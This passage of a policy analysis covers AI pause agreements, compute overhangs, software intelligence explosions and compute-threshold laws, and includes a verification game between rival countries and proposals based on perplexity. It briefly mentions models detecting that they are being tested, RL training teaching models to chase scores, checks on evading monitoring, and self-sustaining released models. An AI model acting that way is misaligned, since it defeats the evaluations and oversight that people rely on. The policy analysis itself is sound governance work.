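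That result doesn't settle the argument, because Gan assumes that a given step in ability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang think fast steps are worse because they leave no time to notice a problem and respond. If they are right, the benefit of a pause is smaller than in Gan's model, and a long enough pause that ends suddenly could do harm.

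One good reply from supporters of a pause is that it would probably slow investment in chips. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so a ban on training would remove one of the main reasons to buy more chips. Investment wouldn't stop, though. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could drive years of economic growth if there were enough data centres to run them. The more easily companies can switch chips from training to serving customers, the less a pause will slow the production of new chips.

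The other reply is that a pause doesn't have to end with everyone racing at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute grows while a developer waits, so a developer that starts late can follow the normal schedule with a small share of its compute. After a 12-month pause, 12.5% of compute would do the work that 50% did before, and after 24 months about 3% would. The rest could go to safety, which would make the overhang an advantage as long as someone could enforce the limit on the share used for development.

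A pause agreement gets harder to enforce as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. After 24 months of compute growth, it would need only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have to catch cheating much sooner. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pausing for five years, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute, or larger gains from cooperation than Gan assumes.

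Plan A also risks the second kind of overhang. According to Forethought, the plan would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035 while trying to slow the discovery of better methods. Forethought doubts that the slowdown would work, because methods that work better at larger scale become easier to notice as compute grows. For example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM on 2026 hardware by a margin researchers could hardly miss.

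### When AI improves AI

The time available for safety work could shrink much faster if AI takes over AI research. Better methods would make the AI systems doing the research more capable, or let the same chips run more of them, and these systems would then find further improvements. Whether this loop accelerates on a fixed stock of chips depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

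If research effort grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes 6 × 2^(1/r − 1) months.

| Returns parameter r | First four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 and 48 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 6 months each | 24 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months | 15 months |

If r is above 1, progress accelerates until something outside the formula stops it, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, the loop slows down. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that methods improve threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold and research effort grew as assumed, r roughly doubles, because ln(10) is 2.1 times ln(3). Epoch AI's article puts the correction at "several-fold".

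But some of the gains in these estimates may have come from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. If the transformer and the Chinchilla rule owe much of their advantage to scale, AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would get less from the same effort. Small experiments are also an unreliable test of new ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. Other methods help only in larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so experiments on models that size would not have revealed the method's value.

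Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, expects such bottlenecks to be strong and doubts that an explosion will happen, but he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15%. AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by producing better training data or finding methods that help at every scale. Forethought adds that larger training runs may reveal methods that nobody can find today, so an explosion that begins with more compute might go further.

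Cheap compute matters most to this loop if large experiments are the bottleneck, because each fall in price lets AI researchers run more of them. If researchers can make rapid progress with small experiments, the loop could run on chips that developers already own, and higher prices would do little to slow it.

There are early signs of the loop. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase, but Anthropic's compute was also growing several-fold a year, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

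### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project expects it to delay dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay of 2 to 3 days in the group's model, which is probably a slight underestimate. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Even a complete halt to capability research would delay these capabilities by less than six weeks if compute kept growing. In Gan's model, a six-week halt by every developer at the start of takeoff delays the end of takeoff by about 15 days.

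Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. These measures act directly on the feedback loop, and Lifland expects more from them.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
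| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Days of delay also don't fully measure the value of a pause for security and alignment work. Six weeks of that work could fix a particular weakness, even if the next dangerous ability arrives almost on schedule.

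Outsiders can't easily check whether that happens. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic set both the original date and the new one, and that the company's October filing for its stock-market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in September, after Anthropic disclosed that it had earlier paused some of its training. He wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies, and said they still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

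## How long can rules based on training compute last as costs fall?

Outsiders can verify a limit only if it applies to something measurable, and most laws and proposals use training compute. A fixed compute threshold may keep identifying the biggest developers for several years, but it stops being a good test of danger much sooner. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3- to 10-fold a year, a training run a tenth of the size can produce the same ability within one to two years.

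### Why laws count FLOP

Governments care about what a model can do, but they can't test a model before it exists. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run in advance, so a government can ask for a risk assessment before training begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is a more objective measure than tests of dangerous abilities. Large runs are also hard to hide, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million, so a threshold at that level exempts nearly all universities and start-ups.

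| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | similar, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | similar, plus yearly independent audits | 2027 |

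Only the EU and California thresholds were in force in late 2026. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

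The three states put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York allows 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and can fine a developer up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

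### Dangerous models below the threshold

The table shows how long a tenfold fall in compute takes at each rate, using the earlier formula for waiting times. It also shows how much compute an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP would need after three years at each rate, and what that compute would cost at 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

| Yearly fall in compute | Time from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP needed after three years | Cost |
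|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 2.4 × 10^24 | $4.9 million |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | $740,000 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10^22 | $20,000 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^19 | $93 |

The cost in the last row is a reason to doubt that the 60-fold rate could last. In 2026, it cost about that much to beat GPT-2, but nobody could match a leading 2023 model for the same money. Even so, a threefold rate would still make a threshold outdated before most legislatures would revise it.

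Many leading models already fall below the American threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, so the totals under California law could be higher if Kaplan's figure leaves those out. Anthropic would probably still have company-wide duties if it has trained even one model above the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, at about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both the American and European thresholds.

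Developers can also build on an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and distillation can produce a capable model that stays under the threshold. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The state removed that clause in March 2026 to match California's wording.

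### Ordinary models above the threshold

As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models with less compute than a threshold specifies, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets also bring ordinary models above it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. This implies that compute per dollar grows 38% a year, which better hardware alone could achieve. The article also credits better algorithms, but they can't make a fixed number of operations cheaper.

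In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross each threshold. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
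|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the second forecast may be too high. If a company with some of the best models of 2026 mostly stayed below 10^26 FLOP, developers are putting less of their compute into large training runs than the older pattern implies.

Maldonado calls the burden on harmless models a "compliance tax", because their developers must pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports that prevent no catastrophe. The states' revenue test spares most small companies this cost, but it would also spare a small company with a dangerous model. The objection is stronger against a ban than against a reporting rule, because a company that can afford a $190 million training run can also afford to write a safety report, while a ban above the same threshold could stop useful work altogether.

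### Models that use more compute when they answer

None of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A threshold at 10^24 FLOP would have covered the older of the two Qwen models compared earlier but not the newer one, which scored higher with less training compute and longer reasoning.

A government could add a threshold for inference, but *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that it would become less effective in the same way, since better methods also reduce the inference needed for a dangerous task. The median cost of the attacks on the simulated company network described earlier fell by more than half from one OpenAI model to the next, which supports this argument. Inference is also harder to police than training because it can run on many small clusters.

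### *The Closing Window*

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a much stricter use of compute thresholds. Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still stop dangerous AI development if they later decided they had to. The regime would work like this:

1. Governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
2. They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
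3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored sites receive them.
4. They restrict research that would weaken the threshold, such as work on better general-purpose training methods.
5. They let rival countries verify all of this.

People could keep using existing models as long as nobody had trained a "catastrophically dangerous" one. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor very small clusters as well.

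As training a dangerous model takes less compute, governments have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually even unmonitored clusters will be large enough to train one. Suppose such a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how long it would be until a small cluster of H100s, each averaging 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, could train one in a year.

| Unmonitored cluster | Compute falls 3 times a year | Compute falls 10 times a year |
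|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 chips | 4.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 chips | 6.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 chip | 8.2 years | 3.9 years |

Newer chips would shorten these times. The times would be longer, perhaps much longer for the smallest clusters, if training methods save less compute in small runs than in large ones. Distributed training, which splits one run among several sites, could let people combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

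The spread of hardware makes these problems worse. Smuggling leaves no sales records, and governments may hide chips in military sites or stockpile them before a ban. Even if most chips stay in large, visible data centres, the hidden ones could be enough for one forbidden training run.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and sorts them by whether governments could undo them.

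| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | better algorithms; new AI paradigms and heavier inference; training a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive on its own |
| Difficult | untracked chips; more widespread chip production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power |
| Reversible | tampering with chip monitors; company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

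Nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't reassure a rival, because training leaves many copies of the weights and there is no known way to prove that all of them are gone.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they decide whether to restrain AI. They would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them. They would also keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and begin talks between the United States and China.

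The irreversible changes are a good reason to start early, but Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so it is unclear how early. The claim that these first steps are cheap is more doubtful. Reporting costs little, but a university that could only rent compute would have been exposed to the rent increases of 2026. The full regime would do far more harm, because restricting methods that improve general-purpose models could also deny those improvements to people who use the models for medicine or teaching. Barnett would allow small runs and training for narrow, safe purposes, but leaves open which research to restrict.

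### How long could two rivals keep an agreement?

Gan turns the problem of verification into a game between a leading country and a follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower advances in two ways:

**follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's ability − follower's ability)**

The δ term represents copying. In the main example, it provides 81% of the follower's progress at first but shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

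Both countries then agree to pause, and each can cheat. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if the other country detects the cheating in time and restarts. Cheating is unattractive if the chance of such detection is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

As compute grows, inspectors have less time to find a secret programme, so they must search harder to keep the chance of detection at 32%. Each country will accept a burden of at most 1.5 for this, the difference between its payoffs from complying and racing.

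| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at 18.9 months, which is the time limit given earlier. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to 10.9 months, so faster growth in compute weakens this kind of agreement too. An agreement that also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader lasts 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

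Rivals have less time when their compute is more equal. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, no agreement could begin at the main example's monitoring cost.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, without evidence about how governments value these outcomes, so the dates aren't forecasts. The main example also treats passing the paused leader as a decisive victory, even though in the model the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first. The more general result, that inspectors have less time as compute grows, doesn't depend on these payoffs.

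### Export controls on chips

Export controls limit a rival's compute, but better algorithms let the rival do more with what it has. If controls leave a country with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise use, the country reaches a given ability about two years late if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and one year late if it rises tenfold every year. The country imposing the controls benefits from better algorithms too. Controls can therefore preserve a lead for as long as the difference in compute lasts, but they can't permanently keep a rival from reaching a given ability.

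*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that the controls may also slow the rival's discovery of new methods, because experiments take compute. This slowdown matters less if the rival can copy the leader's methods. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the rival's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. The two cuts are to different things and the model omits their costs, but the results suggest that protecting algorithms could matter as much as restricting chips.

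Export controls also help keep chips where governments can count them. That benefit lasts longer than any particular compute threshold, though smuggling reduces it.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The European Commission can do this without a new law, and the AI Act lists algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons to do so. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill originally let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but now a state department only makes yearly recommendations.

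Lowering the threshold makes the rules apply to more harmless work. If the EU cut its threshold by two-thirds every year, it would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. A run of that size costs about $80,000 at the rental price used earlier, so the rules would apply to many university groups.

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold, a model exactly at the threshold this year could be matched next year with a fifteenth of the new threshold. A relative threshold therefore suits rules about unknown dangers in the newest models better than rules about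 an ability already known to be dangerous, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that ability falls.

### Measuring abilities or companies instead

Maldonado wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal testing centre, to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's capabilities and impact as well as its training compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could therefore apply the strict rules to ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

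Tests measure what governments care about, but only after someone has trained the model, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Testing every small model would also be expensive. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to choose which models need closer evaluation. This is sensible as long as regulators can also examine models below the threshold when they have reason to worry.

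Another option, suggested by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is to regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a threshold. This would count spending on reinforcement learning, experiments and internal use, and a company couldn't avoid regulation by training more efficiently unless it also spent less. The rule would work well for regulating large developers, but like most training thresholds, it would miss a small group that fine-tunes a downloaded model.

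### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggested limits based on log-perplexity, another name for pre-training loss. This measure accounts for some gains in efficiency. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

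Under a limit based on perplexity, developers would agree not to go below a chosen value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68–0.70. If a new method reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit would still apply, but a FLOP threshold would not cover the model. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considered perplexity a much better basis than compute alone.

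OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and a score doesn't correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and small gains near it may bring large jumps in ability. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training.

Kaplan's reply of 4 December focused on that last weakness. The table gives the figures IT之家 reported for OpenAI's models, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

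| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty training environments can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals.

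Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research. He also proposed placing outside auditors inside companies and making developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. These measures cover reasoning models far better than a single compute threshold does, and they would not go out of date each time training became more efficient. But most of them require access to the models, whereas inspectors can estimate compute from chips and electricity. They would work best for developers that cooperate, and a government would still need to track large clusters to find developers that don't.
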